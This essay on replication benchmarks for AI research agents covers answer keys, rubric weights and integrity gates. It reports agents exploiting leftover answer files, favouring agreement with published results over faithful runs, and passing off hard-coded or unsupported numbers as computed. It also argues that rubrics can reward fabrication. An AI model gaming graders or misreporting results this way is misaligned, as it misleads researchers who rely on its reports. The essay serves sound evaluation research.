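Most replication rubrics require an agent to support a paper's claims and assume that those claims are true. On PaperBench, for example, an agent that gets a different result from the paper loses credit even when the paper is wrong. Some benchmarks use an answer key other than the paper. CORE-Bench uses the output of the paper's original code, REPRO-Bench uses experts' reports on whether a paper's results can be reproduced, and ReplicatorBench uses human studies that tested a claim on new data.

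### Questions about the authors' code

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent each paper's code and data, so the task is reproduction rather than replication. The 90 papers come from computer science, medicine and social science. The team took them from Code Ocean, a website that hosts research code with everything needed to run it, and confirmed that the code worked.

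The test set has 45 papers, each with one or more questions about its results. One question asks which study group had the highest median value of a heart measurement. At the hardest of three levels, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets the code, the data and an introductory file, but no setup instructions. It has to install the software, run the right scripts and find the answers in the output.

To make the answer key, the team ran each paper's code three times. Many programs involve randomness, so a number counts as correct if it falls within a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the next run's result 95% of the time. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the usual formula is

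m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ m ± 4.97s

If the three runs give accuracies of 91.2%, 91.5% and 91.8%, the standard deviation s is 0.3 percentage points, and any answer from 90.0% to 93.0% is correct. The tolerance is based on how much the program's results vary between runs, so nobody has to choose a reasonable margin.

If the authors mistyped a number in a table, an agent that runs their code still gets credit for the correct number. But any bug in the code carries over to the answer key. The task is also much narrower than PaperBench's. *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, an article in the team's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, calls it "a far more limited task than replication".

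### Mistakes in the key

In 2024, the best agent that Siegel and colleagues tested solved 22.2% of CORE-Bench's hardest tasks. In December 2025, Kapoor declared the benchmark solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% in the team's agent program, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and it scored 78%. After the team corrected grading errors, the score rose to 95%.

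The errors affected nine tasks. Some programs had given exactly the same result in all three of the team's runs, so s was zero and the interval shrank to a single number. The grader then rejected answers that differed only in a distant decimal place. Some questions were vague enough that a valid reading led to a different answer. One paper's code downloaded its data from an address that no longer worked, so the team removed that task.

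According to Kapoor, many such errors come to light only when agents are good enough. When the best agents solved a fifth of the tasks, most failures were the agents' fault, so nobody had much reason to suspect the key. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Opus 4.5 failed ten of the 45 tasks under automatic grading and only two after the corrections.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later searched the agents' logs more thoroughly and found errors in 15 tasks, including wrong answers in the key and tasks that no agent could solve. They also found shortcuts in 20 tasks, such as an answer left in a file from an earlier run. Wrong keys had lowered the scores and shortcuts had raised them, so even the 95% was not accurate.

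CORE-Bench v1.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, has 39 tasks. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved all of them, and several agents using OpenAI models had each missed only one. Two agents also solved all 19 tasks in a companion set, drawn mainly from engineering and physics. Accuracy on this kind of reproduction no longer distinguishes the best agents from one another.

In the logs, agents that found the cause of a problem and fixed it got the right answer 95% of the time. Agents that gave up on the paper's code and rewrote it succeeded 68% of the time, even though they could consult the original. The gap was about the same on the 26 papers where agents had tried both, so it doesn't seem to be explained by rewriting being more common on harder papers.

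### Rating a paper from 1 to 4

Every paper in CORE-Bench can be reproduced, so an agent never has to conclude that a published result is wrong. *REPRO-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can reach that conclusion. The agent gets a social-science paper, its code and data, and a list of its major findings, and rates the paper's reproducibility from 1 to 4. The correct rating comes from a public report by experts who had already examined the paper.

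Of the 112 papers, 92 come from a project in which 347 researchers checked 110 articles from leading economics and political-science journals. Hu, Zhang and colleagues added 20 papers with known problems, including seven from a database of retractions and two whose flaws critics had detailed on Twitter.

The middle levels are for papers whose main findings hold despite some flaw. In one level 2 paper, the code handled missing gender values inconsistently. In a level 3 paper, someone rounded 3.848 to 3.85 and then to 3.9, instead of directly to 3.8.

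The best existing agent chose the correct level for 21.4% of the papers, and an improved agent from the benchmark's designers reached 36.6%. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with separate agents to run the code and judge the results. It reached 44.6%, but rating every paper 4 would have scored 42.9%.

| Level | Meaning | Papers | Rated correctly by PaperRepro |
|---|---|---|---|
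| 1 | Major findings can't be reproduced | 20 | 85% |
| 2 | Minor errors or inconsistencies in the code | 36 | 14% |
| 3 | Minor errors in reporting, such as rounding | 8 | 11% |
| 4 | Major findings fully reproducible | 48 | 56% |

PaperRepro's 85% on level 1 is less impressive than it looks, because the system also tended to give a 1 when it couldn't get a paper's code to work. It gave that rating correctly to 17 papers and wrongly to 32, so about two-thirds of the papers it rated irreproducible didn't belong there. In 14 of the 32 cases it had failed to set up the software, and in seven it had chosen the wrong script or run the scripts in the wrong order.

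The low scores on levels 2 and 3 have another cause. An agent can recognize a level 4 paper by running the code and comparing the tables, but to recognize a level 2 paper it has to read the code critically even though the results match, and notice a mistake that leaves the main findings intact. Of the 112 papers, 44 are on the middle levels, meaning they are only partly reproducible. A rubric that checked only whether the findings could be reproduced would pass most of those papers and miss their flaws.

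People also find the levels hard to assign. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the benchmark and corrected 13 of its 112 entries, some of which had ratings that reflected problems outside the findings the agent was supposed to check. On the corrected version, PaperRepro scored 50.9%, while rating every entry 4 would have scored 45.5%. PaperRepro ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Current agents would probably fail far less often at setting up software, but it is harder to predict how much better they would be at noticing small mistakes in code that runs.

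### Claims that failed on new data

Even a fully reproducible finding may be a fluke. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a claim holds on new data, which it calls replication. Its 39 claims come from SCORE, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. For each claim, a human team published its plan in advance, including its criteria for success, usually a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Twenty claims met their criteria and 19 did not, so an agent that always predicted that the claim would replicate would be right about half the time.

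The benchmark follows the human teams' procedure in three stages, with 3,128 checkpoints in total:

- **Extraction:** The agent records 24 facts about each claim and the original study, then searches the web for new data.
- **Generation:** It writes a plan with 30 parts and runs the analysis. Ten checkpoints cover whether it set up the software, ran the code and saved the results.
- **Interpretation:** It compares its results with the original study in 13 respects and decides whether the claim met the criteria.

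GPT-4o grades most checkpoints by comparing the agent's work with human-written documents. Nguyen and colleagues report each stage separately and don't combine them into one score, so they didn't have to choose weights. A plain average over all checkpoints would have been a poor choice, because the 39 final verdicts would carry only 1.2% of the weight.

| | Extracting facts | Planning | Running the analysis | Interpreting | Correct verdicts |
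|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64 | 79 | 95 | 91 | 77% |
| o3 | 61 | 84 | 95 | 95 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 77 | 80 | 82 | 62% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63 | 69 | 69 | 87 | 49% |

GPT-5 gave the correct verdict on 30 of the 39 claims. With so few claims, its true rate could be from about 62% to 87%. In these runs the agents received the new data and a human-written program to analyse it, which should have made the verdicts fairly easy. When GPT-5 had to write the program itself, it agreed with the human teams less often. Without being given the data, the agents would rarely have reached a verdict, because even the best web searches found all the necessary data for only three of 19 claims.

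The scores for o3 show the limits of grading by checkpoints. The model scored almost perfectly on running the analysis and on interpretation, yet it got a third of the verdicts wrong. An agent can complete every step and describe its results well even if a small error has changed them. In these tests, the agents first translated programs in other languages into Python, and Nguyen and colleagues found that this sometimes altered the numbers.

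The benchmark counts "inconclusive" as a wrong verdict. An agent whose program has crashed is therefore better off guessing, even though a researcher would much rather be told about the crash.

The human verdicts aren't certain either. A new study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five, and ReplicatorBench would then mark an agent wrong for correctly concluding that the claim held up. Still, the answer key comes from people who tested the claim without having to assume it was true.

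### Errors in published numbers

*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, September 2026) had a language model rerun the code behind 4,452 articles from five leading economics journals. The model flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. For most of these articles, a rubric that copied every published number would probably include at least one that the article's own code doesn't produce.

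This doesn't mean that 78% of the articles are wrong. An economics article can report hundreds of numbers, and one discrepancy is enough for a flag. If an article has 100 numbers and each has an independent 1.5% chance of a discrepancy, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ = 0.78

A flag rate of 78% is therefore compatible with 98.5% of the numbers being right. Some flags may also be the model's mistakes. The work is still in progress, especially on the appendices.

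Studies that look for serious errors find fewer problems. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project that supplied most of REPRO-Bench's papers reproduced more than 85% of the claims it checked. Brodeur and colleagues caution that this might be an "optimistic upper bound", because they chose journals that require authors to share data and code. In a check of 100 papers recently accepted by top economics journals, AI models and a human reviewer flagged 4,158 issues, but only one paper in ten had a grave error, according to a report by The Economist quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026).

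Even a correct number can be a poor target if small changes to the data move it a lot. Schwartz and colleagues tested 1,908 articles by removing a single unit of data, such as one person or one country. In 963 of them, this changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. A replicator who cleaned the data slightly differently could miss such a number by a wide margin, even if neither she nor the original authors made a mistake.

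Machine learning, the subject of PaperBench, has similar problems. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an attempt to reproduce 18 studies of language models, in which none of the studies with working code could be fully reproduced. It also cites evidence from 17 scientific fields of data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training and makes a model look better than it is.

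### How a rubric treats a false claim

Suppose a paper reports that a new method raises an image classifier's accuracy from 90% to 93%, but the whole gain comes from test images that leaked into the training set. An agent builds the method correctly from the text, keeps the two sets separate, and gets 90% both with and without the method. Its experiment is sounder than the paper's, but if the result leaves carry 30% of the weight and require the published gain, the agent scores 70%. An agent that repeats the leak scores 100%, as does one that keeps changing the setup until it gets 93%.

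*Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) lists using the paper as the answer key as a weakness of replication benchmarks, since many articles contain errors and some are fraudulent. It adds that a collection of failed replications would itself be scientifically valuable. A rubric based on the paper's results gives an agent no reason to report such a failure and some reason to hide it. This risk remains even when agents have the original code. Alizadeh and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex on social-science papers and describe agents putting agreement with the reported results ahead of running the code faithfully.

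The problem hardly affected PaperBench's scores in early 2025, when agents earned almost no credit for results. It matters more as agents improve, as happened on CORE-Bench. If a tenth of the weight on results is assigned to false claims, an honest agent can earn at most 90% of that credit. A higher score would mean the agent had repeated the paper's errors or copied its numbers.

### Choosing papers that are probably right

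Benchmark designers can reply that they choose their papers carefully. PaperBench uses papers that a conference singled out and has an author check each rubric. Kohler and colleagues used only papers that people had already reproduced, and the experts behind PaperBenchX ran every experiment themselves before writing a rubric. This kind of checking is also getting faster. In a small randomized trial by Nadgir and colleagues, people using an AI agent reproduced a result in about half the time it took by hand, though the trial didn't establish whether the reproduced results were correct.

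These precautions remove some errors more reliably than others. Rerunning a paper's code exposes misprints and broken programs but repeats any data leak. Rebuilding the experiment from the text is more likely to expose the leak than a rerun or an author's review. CORE-Bench ran every paper's code by hand, and its answer key still contained mistakes.

For ranking agents, careful selection may be enough, because a few false claims lower every honest agent's score by about the same amount. But if every selected claim is true, an agent that confirms whatever it reads gets full marks, and the benchmark doesn't test whether it would notice a false one. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues included claims that had failed to replicate.

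Another option is to keep the published result as a provisional answer key and investigate when a good attempt disagrees with it. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), which tests agents on studies of US cancer records, has a model sort failed results by cause. Its categories separate an agent's mistakes, such as selecting the wrong patients, from missing data and papers that don't describe their analysis precisely enough. A grader could use a similar procedure to decide whether a failed Result Match leaf should lower the agent's score.

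### When an agent finds nothing

Giving credit for negative results would create a different risk, because an agent can easily miss a real effect by testing for it badly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. The agents got the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, without the papers themselves, and had to answer them through their own research. An author of each paper then graded the result. The study didn't test replication, though Falck and colleagues cite it as showing that agents struggle with the scientific side of replication.

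Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. It ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering without human help, except for one bug in the agent program. But the authors rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, then abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent looked for signs inside a model that would warn when new data differed from the data the model was built for. It tried six measures of its own design, found no advantage, and concluded that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. The author who graded this paper called the conclusion "a huge leap".

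Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, so their weakness was in judging what a failed test proves. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human graders, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. The study covers only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and newer models may do better.

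An agent with the same habit could declare a true claim false after one underpowered experiment. A rubric that credits failed replications would therefore need leaves that check whether the experiment could have detected the effect. These might require a large enough sample, several training runs, or a check that the same setup can detect an effect already known to be real.

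## How much the choice of weights changes a score

A rubric that gave credit for sound but failed replications would need extra leaves, and each would take weight from code, execution or results. No experiment can establish how much an adequate sample should count relative to a correct loss function, so the designers of these benchmarks have to choose the weights themselves, and they have chosen quite differently.

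### Who chose the weights

| Benchmark | Who wrote the rubric or answer key | Role of the papers' authors | Who set the weights | How the parts combine | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | OpenAI engineers | One per paper checked the rubric | The engineers, with the author | Weighted average up a tree | None |
| ReplicationBench | Mostly the papers' authors | Wrote questions and tolerances | The designers: papers count equally, as do tasks within a paper | Average of right and wrong answers | None |
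| Paper2Code (author study) | No one | Ranked finished programs | Each author, implicitly | Rankings | None |
| Replica | Claude Opus 4.7 | Four commented afterwards | The designers: 20% for each of five dimensions | Plain average | None |
| PaperBenchX | Outside experts | None | The expert who built the task | Weighted average | Above 90% |
| CORE-Bench | The designers, by running the original code | Supplied the code | No explicit weights | Share of tasks solved | None |
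| ReplicatorBench | Human teams that tested the claims | None | No overall weights | Stages reported separately | None |

Even without explicit weights, a benchmark's mix of tasks affects its scores. CORE-Bench counts every task once, so a field with more tasks has more influence on the total. Medical papers supply 13 of the 45 tasks in CORE-Bench Hard (29%) but 16 of the 39 in the corrected version that Nadgir and colleagues describe (41%). That shift would raise the score of an agent that is unusually good at medical statistics, even if the agent had not improved.

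### Two attempts, two winners

Suppose attempt A scores 0.9 on code, 0.6 on execution and 0.2 on results, while attempt B scores 0.6 on all three. The table shows their totals under four sets of weights.

| | Code | Execution | Results | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench's leaf counts, all papers together | 44.2% | 49.0% | 6.8% | **0.705** | 0.600 |
| PaperBench's leaf counts, averaged by paper | 53% | 33% | 14% | **0.703** | 0.600 |
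| Equal thirds | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.567 | **0.600** |
| Two-thirds on results | 16.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0.383 | **0.600** |

The first two rows use leaf counts from Starace and colleagues in place of PaperBench's weights, which may be divided quite differently. The last row is close to what PaperBenchX seems to do, with about two-thirds of the weight on Validation.

Both attempts score 0.6 on execution, so its weight doesn't affect the gap between them. If c is the weight on code and r the weight on results, then

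A − B = 0.3c − 0.4r

A leads only when code's weight, c, is more than 4/3 of the results' weight, r. If code carries more than 4/7 of the total weight, or about 57%, A leads however the rest is divided. Code's share in PaperBench is roughly 50% to 59% by the earlier estimates. Even at 50%, B would win only if results carried more than 37.5%, which is unlikely because they make up 14% of the leaves in an average paper. A would therefore probably win on PaperBench, although many scientists would prefer B because it got much closer to the paper's findings.

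B scores 0.6 under any weights because it scores 0.6 on all three parts, while A's total can be anything from 0.2 to 0.9 depending on the weights. The more uneven an attempt is, the more its score depends on the weights, and the attempts on PaperBench in early 2025 were very uneven. If code, execution and results each counted for a third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score would fall from 21.0% to about 12.6%, o1 with IterativeAgent's from 24.4% to 15.9%, and the best human attempts' from 41.4% to 33.9%. This assumes that the separate scores for the three parts can be averaged this way. The order would stay the same, but anyone reading the percentage as the share of a paper replicated would get a figure about eight points lower.

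Builders of composite indicators, such as indices of national development, have dealt with this problem for decades. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 2008) explains that weights in an average determine how much of a gain on one component makes up for a loss on another, even when the designer meant them as measures of importance. With the pooled leaf counts as weights, for example, one point gained on code makes up for 6.5 points lost on results. An author who agreed that code was "more important" might not have agreed to that trade-off.

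### Why rankings often survive

Changing the weights usually affects rankings less than scores. If the three stages of PaperBenchX counted equally, all ten contestants' scores would rise by about 5 to 9 points, and only Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would change places. Even that swap is doubtful, because Kimi K3's published lead over Qwen3.8-Max is 2.5 points, and no fixed weights could produce a lead above 0.6 points from their stage averages. Something else must affect the published scores, perhaps missing submissions.

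Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a much more thorough test on a different task in *ReFigBench*. Agents had to turn 1,000 diagrams from research papers into editable PowerPoint slides. A judge gave each slide up to 20 points for text, 30 for diagram structure, 15 for layout, 25 for editability and 10 for visual detail. Fan and colleagues stored all five scores for each of the 10,000 slides, so they could recalculate the totals under other weights without regrading. They compared twelve sets of weights, including their own, with editability worth from 0 to 40 points.

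The ranking of the ten combinations of model and software hardly changed. Its correlation with the original ranking, where 1 means an identical order, never fell below 0.95. The four combinations that used GPT-5.5 always ranked in the top four, though a different one came first when editability was worth 40 points.

*ReproScore* (Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues, 2026) found similar stability in its scores for the code that researchers publish with their papers. The tool scores a repository from 0 to 100 on how ready it is for someone else to run. Raising or lowering any one weight by up to half left at least 95% of the pairs among 423 repositories in the same order.

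Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) made the classic case that the choice of weights often matters little. In formulas that predict outcomes such as students' later performance from several measurements, equal weights often worked about as well as carefully fitted ones, provided that each weight had the correct sign. When measurements tend to rise and fall together, moving weight from one to another changes the total little. Scores on different parts of a rubric often rise and fall together, since an agent that writes better research code usually gets more of it to run.

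But Dawes could check his formulas against later outcomes, and a replication rubric usually has none to check against. A ranking that barely changes with the weights can still be wrong. Samuel and colleagues compared their readiness scores with records of whether each repository's notebooks had run. A randomly chosen working repository scored higher than a failing one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They tried 126 sets of weights, and the best reached 58%. One repository scored 54 and failed during installation, while another scored 14 and ran. Samuel and colleagues intended the score to diagnose problems rather than predict success, and it did help to distinguish kinds of failure. Better weights could not have made it a good predictor, because its parts contained so little information about whether the code would run.

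### When the parts pull against each other

Weights matter much more when agents that do well on one part tend to do badly on another. Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DOGBENCH*, tested whether agents could keep software manuals up to date. Some changes to a program require new documentation and others don't, so the benchmark measures both the quality of an agent's edits and how often it correctly leaves the manual alone. The published score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either part is low:

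harmonic mean = 2 × quality × abstention / (quality + abstention)

The last column of the table shows what a plain average would have given.

| | Quality of edits | Correct abstentions | Harmonic mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 34.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.1 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 30.1 | 82.9 | 44.2 | 56.5 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 34.6 | 60.0 | 43.9 | 47.3 |
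| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1 | 85.7 | 41.2 | 56.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.8 | 57.1 | 40.0 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.0 | 28.6 | 34.0 | 35.3 |

With a plain average, GLM 5.2 would come first, Claude Opus 4.8 would rise from fifth to second, and GPT-5.6 Sol would fall from second to fifth. If only the quality of edits counted, GPT-5.6 Sol would be first and GPT-5.5 would go from last to second. The two GPT models rarely miss a necessary edit, but they make many unnecessary ones. A replication rubric could have the same conflict if it rewarded agents both for completing every experiment and for admitting which ones failed.

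ReFigBench also had a comparison that depended on the weights. Fan and colleagues wanted to know whether agents did better with a specialized PowerPoint toolkit than with ordinary code. The toolkit improved the accuracy of the text, but its arrows were usually loose shapes that didn't stay attached when someone moved a box. For the model MiniMax-M3, the toolkit cost 2.43 of the 25 points for editability and gained 2.47 of the other 75, which is practically a tie. If editability is worth w points out of 100 and the other weights keep their proportions, then

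effect of the toolkit = (100 − w) × 2.47/75 − w × 2.43/25

The toolkit's effect on MiniMax-M3's score is +3.3 points when editability has no weight, zero when its weight, w, is 25.3, and −1.9 when w is 40. The toolkit therefore helps MiniMax-M3 only when w is below about 25, which is the weight Fan and colleagues chose. The other reversals occur at weights further from 25. GPT-5.5 running in Claude Code lost 2.2 points with the toolkit, and this became a gain only when editability was worth less than about 7 points.

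Fan and colleagues could partly check their weights against 4,270 blind judgments in which people compared the slides directly. People favoured the toolkit for four of the five combinations of model and agent program, including two where the rubric favoured ordinary code. Lowering the weight on editability brought the rubric closer to these preferences. This suggests that editability mattered less to these people than its weight in the rubric implied, although it might have mattered more to someone who had to revise the slides.

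### Equal, published and fixed weights

Benchmark designers often choose equal weights because people disagree about what matters. Liu and colleagues asked maintainers of software projects to review the DoGBench rubrics, and the maintainers agreed much less about secondary requirements than the designers needed. They differed on how much style mattered and on whether users needed comprehensive manuals or a short, easy path. Liu and colleagues concluded that no single set of weights would represent these preferences, so DoGBench counts every requirement equally, apart from a special penalty for critical failures. They publish the priority labels so that users of the benchmark can apply their own weights.

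Counting every requirement equally still gives some topics more weight than others, because a topic with four requirements counts four times as much as a topic with one. Liu and colleagues found that their machine-written rubrics had more requirements than the maintainers' own lists, and that some requirements overlapped, so one omission could lower the score by several points. Merging the overlapping requirements sometimes lost important distinctions, so they left them separate. PaperBench's tree avoids this particular problem.

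Samuel and colleagues instead let each community publish its own weights. ReproScore stores them in a file with a name and version number, so a reader can see which weights produced a score and recalculate it with different ones. The table compares the default weights, which Samuel and colleagues call "expert-informed", with their example weights for a bioinformatics archive.

| | Software environment | Access to data | Documentation | Portable code | Signs of repeatable results |
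|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Bioinformatics example | 35% | 40% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

Full marks for documentation and portable code together are worth 35 points under the default weights and 15 under the bioinformatics weights. Samuel and colleagues wrote the bioinformatics weights as an illustration, so they don't show what bioinformaticians would choose. The approach would suit PaperBench well. Its rubrics are already public, and if OpenAI also published the judge's grade for every leaf, anyone could easily recalculate the scores with different weights.

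Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *ARA*, use the same weights for papers in every field. Their system estimates whether someone could reconstruct a paper's work from its text. One score measures how fully the paper describes each step, with 30% of the weight on data and assumptions, 40% on methods and experiments, and 30% on results. A separate score measures how well the steps connect, for example whether every figure can be traced to an experiment. Fixed weights make papers from different fields easier to compare, but they are appropriate only if a missing dataset matters as much in theoretical physics as in medicine.

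Riehl and colleagues then combine the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A paper with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.3, whereas a plain average would give 0.5. A high score can still make up for a low one unless the low one is zero, although they say the method prevents this. For example, scores of 1 and 0.25 give the same result as two scores of 0.5. The UN adopted a geometric mean for its Human Development Index in 2010 for a similar reason, to make it harder for a high income to offset poor health or schooling.

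In the earlier example, an equally weighted geometric mean would lower attempt A from 0.567 to 0.476 and leave B at 0.6. This mean would have been a poor choice for PaperBench in 2025 because o1 scored 0.0% on results, so its total would have been zero no matter how much good code it wrote.

### Failures that cancel the rest

In Replica, Falck and colleagues weight five dimensions equally, so an attempt with zero for integrity can still score 0.8. Even if integrity counted for 50%, the attempt could score 0.5. The alternative is a gate, which an attempt must pass before the rest of its score counts. PaperBench has a gate for cheating and gives zero to any agent that uses a blacklisted source.

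*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, released in October, in which gates are central. Agents get a paper with its code and data and carry out a follow-up study that one of its authors has proposed, rather than replicating the paper. Ten scientists contributed 15 such studies and described what a successful one would have to establish. Claude Opus 5 turned their descriptions into rubrics, to which the scientists made 112 edits. Unlike PaperBench's agents, these agents knew all the conditions in advance.

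A submission is valid only if it passes every item on integrity, completeness and the scientist's conditions for success. Of 135 submissions by nine agents, 21 passed every integrity item: 11 by GPT-6 Astra, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5. One submission was complete, and none met all of a scientist's conditions. If passing 90% of the integrity items had been enough, 31 submissions would have met the integrity requirement.

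The case for gates is that some failures make the rest of the work worthless. In ReFigBench, GPT-5.5 redrew a diagram of a video-processing method with nearly every arrow pointing backwards, so the slide showed the reverse of the published method. The slide still received 22 of the 25 points for editability and an unremarkable total. Fan and colleagues give zero to files that won't open and at most 50 points to slides that are probably just a pasted image, but neither rule covers reversed arrows. Replication has close equivalents, such as a simulation of the wrong antenna or a table of invented numbers, which would leave a reader who relied on them worse off than having nothing.

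Averages are better at showing progress. On the final measure in *Into the Unknown*, all nine agents scored zero, but GPT-6 Astra satisfied 84% of the items on completeness and success, while GLM-5.3 satisfied 44%. Without those averages, we couldn't tell which agent was closer to doing the work, or whether next year's models had improved. This information is even more important in training. Falck and colleagues trained their agent by comparing eight attempts at each task. If a gate had reduced all eight scores to zero, the agent would have had nothing to learn from. But if fabrication lowers the score by only 20 points, training may teach the agent to fabricate whenever that gains more than 20 points elsewhere.

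Gates also magnify the judge's mistakes. The integrity rubrics in *Into the Unknown* had about 18 items per submission. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of items at random, a faultless submission would lose two points out of 100 on average, but it would pass all 18 items just 70% of the time. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the submissions. The original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six of them on integrity and the second judge passed 12, although the two agreed on 81% of the individual integrity items. Both judges ranked the OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight agents in the same order, so the ranking was more stable than the pass rate.

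A strict gate treats every failure that triggers it as equally serious. Lee and colleagues describe the 114 submissions that failed on integrity as "not honest", but details from Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that many were careless. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked a sample of numbers from 18 submissions by hand and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Such errors should lose marks because a wrong number can mislead a reader whatever its origin, but it is less clear that a single one should fail a whole submission.

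Some designers use a penalty that is harsher than averaging but milder than a gate. In DoGBench, an edit that fails a critical requirement, for example by inventing a command, can score at most 60. An edit that meets 95% of the requirements but fails a critical one ranks below an edit that meets 61% with no critical failures. The cap doesn't affect edits that would have scored below 60 anyway. Liu and colleagues say they chose 60 as a matter of policy and did not derive it from maintainers' decisions. ReproScore reduces low scores more gradually. If a repository gets 20 out of 100 for its software environment, where the threshold is 40, ReproScore lowers that score to about 14 before weighting it. The reduction barely changed how well the total score predicted success, and Samuel and colleagues defend it as a statement of what an archive should accept.

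A gate's effect depends most on which requirements it includes. Two of the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown* presented hard-coded results as if the agent had computed them, while 90 had some mismatch between the paper and the code. A gate for hard-coded results alone would have passed 133 submissions, and a gate for mismatches alone would have passed 45.
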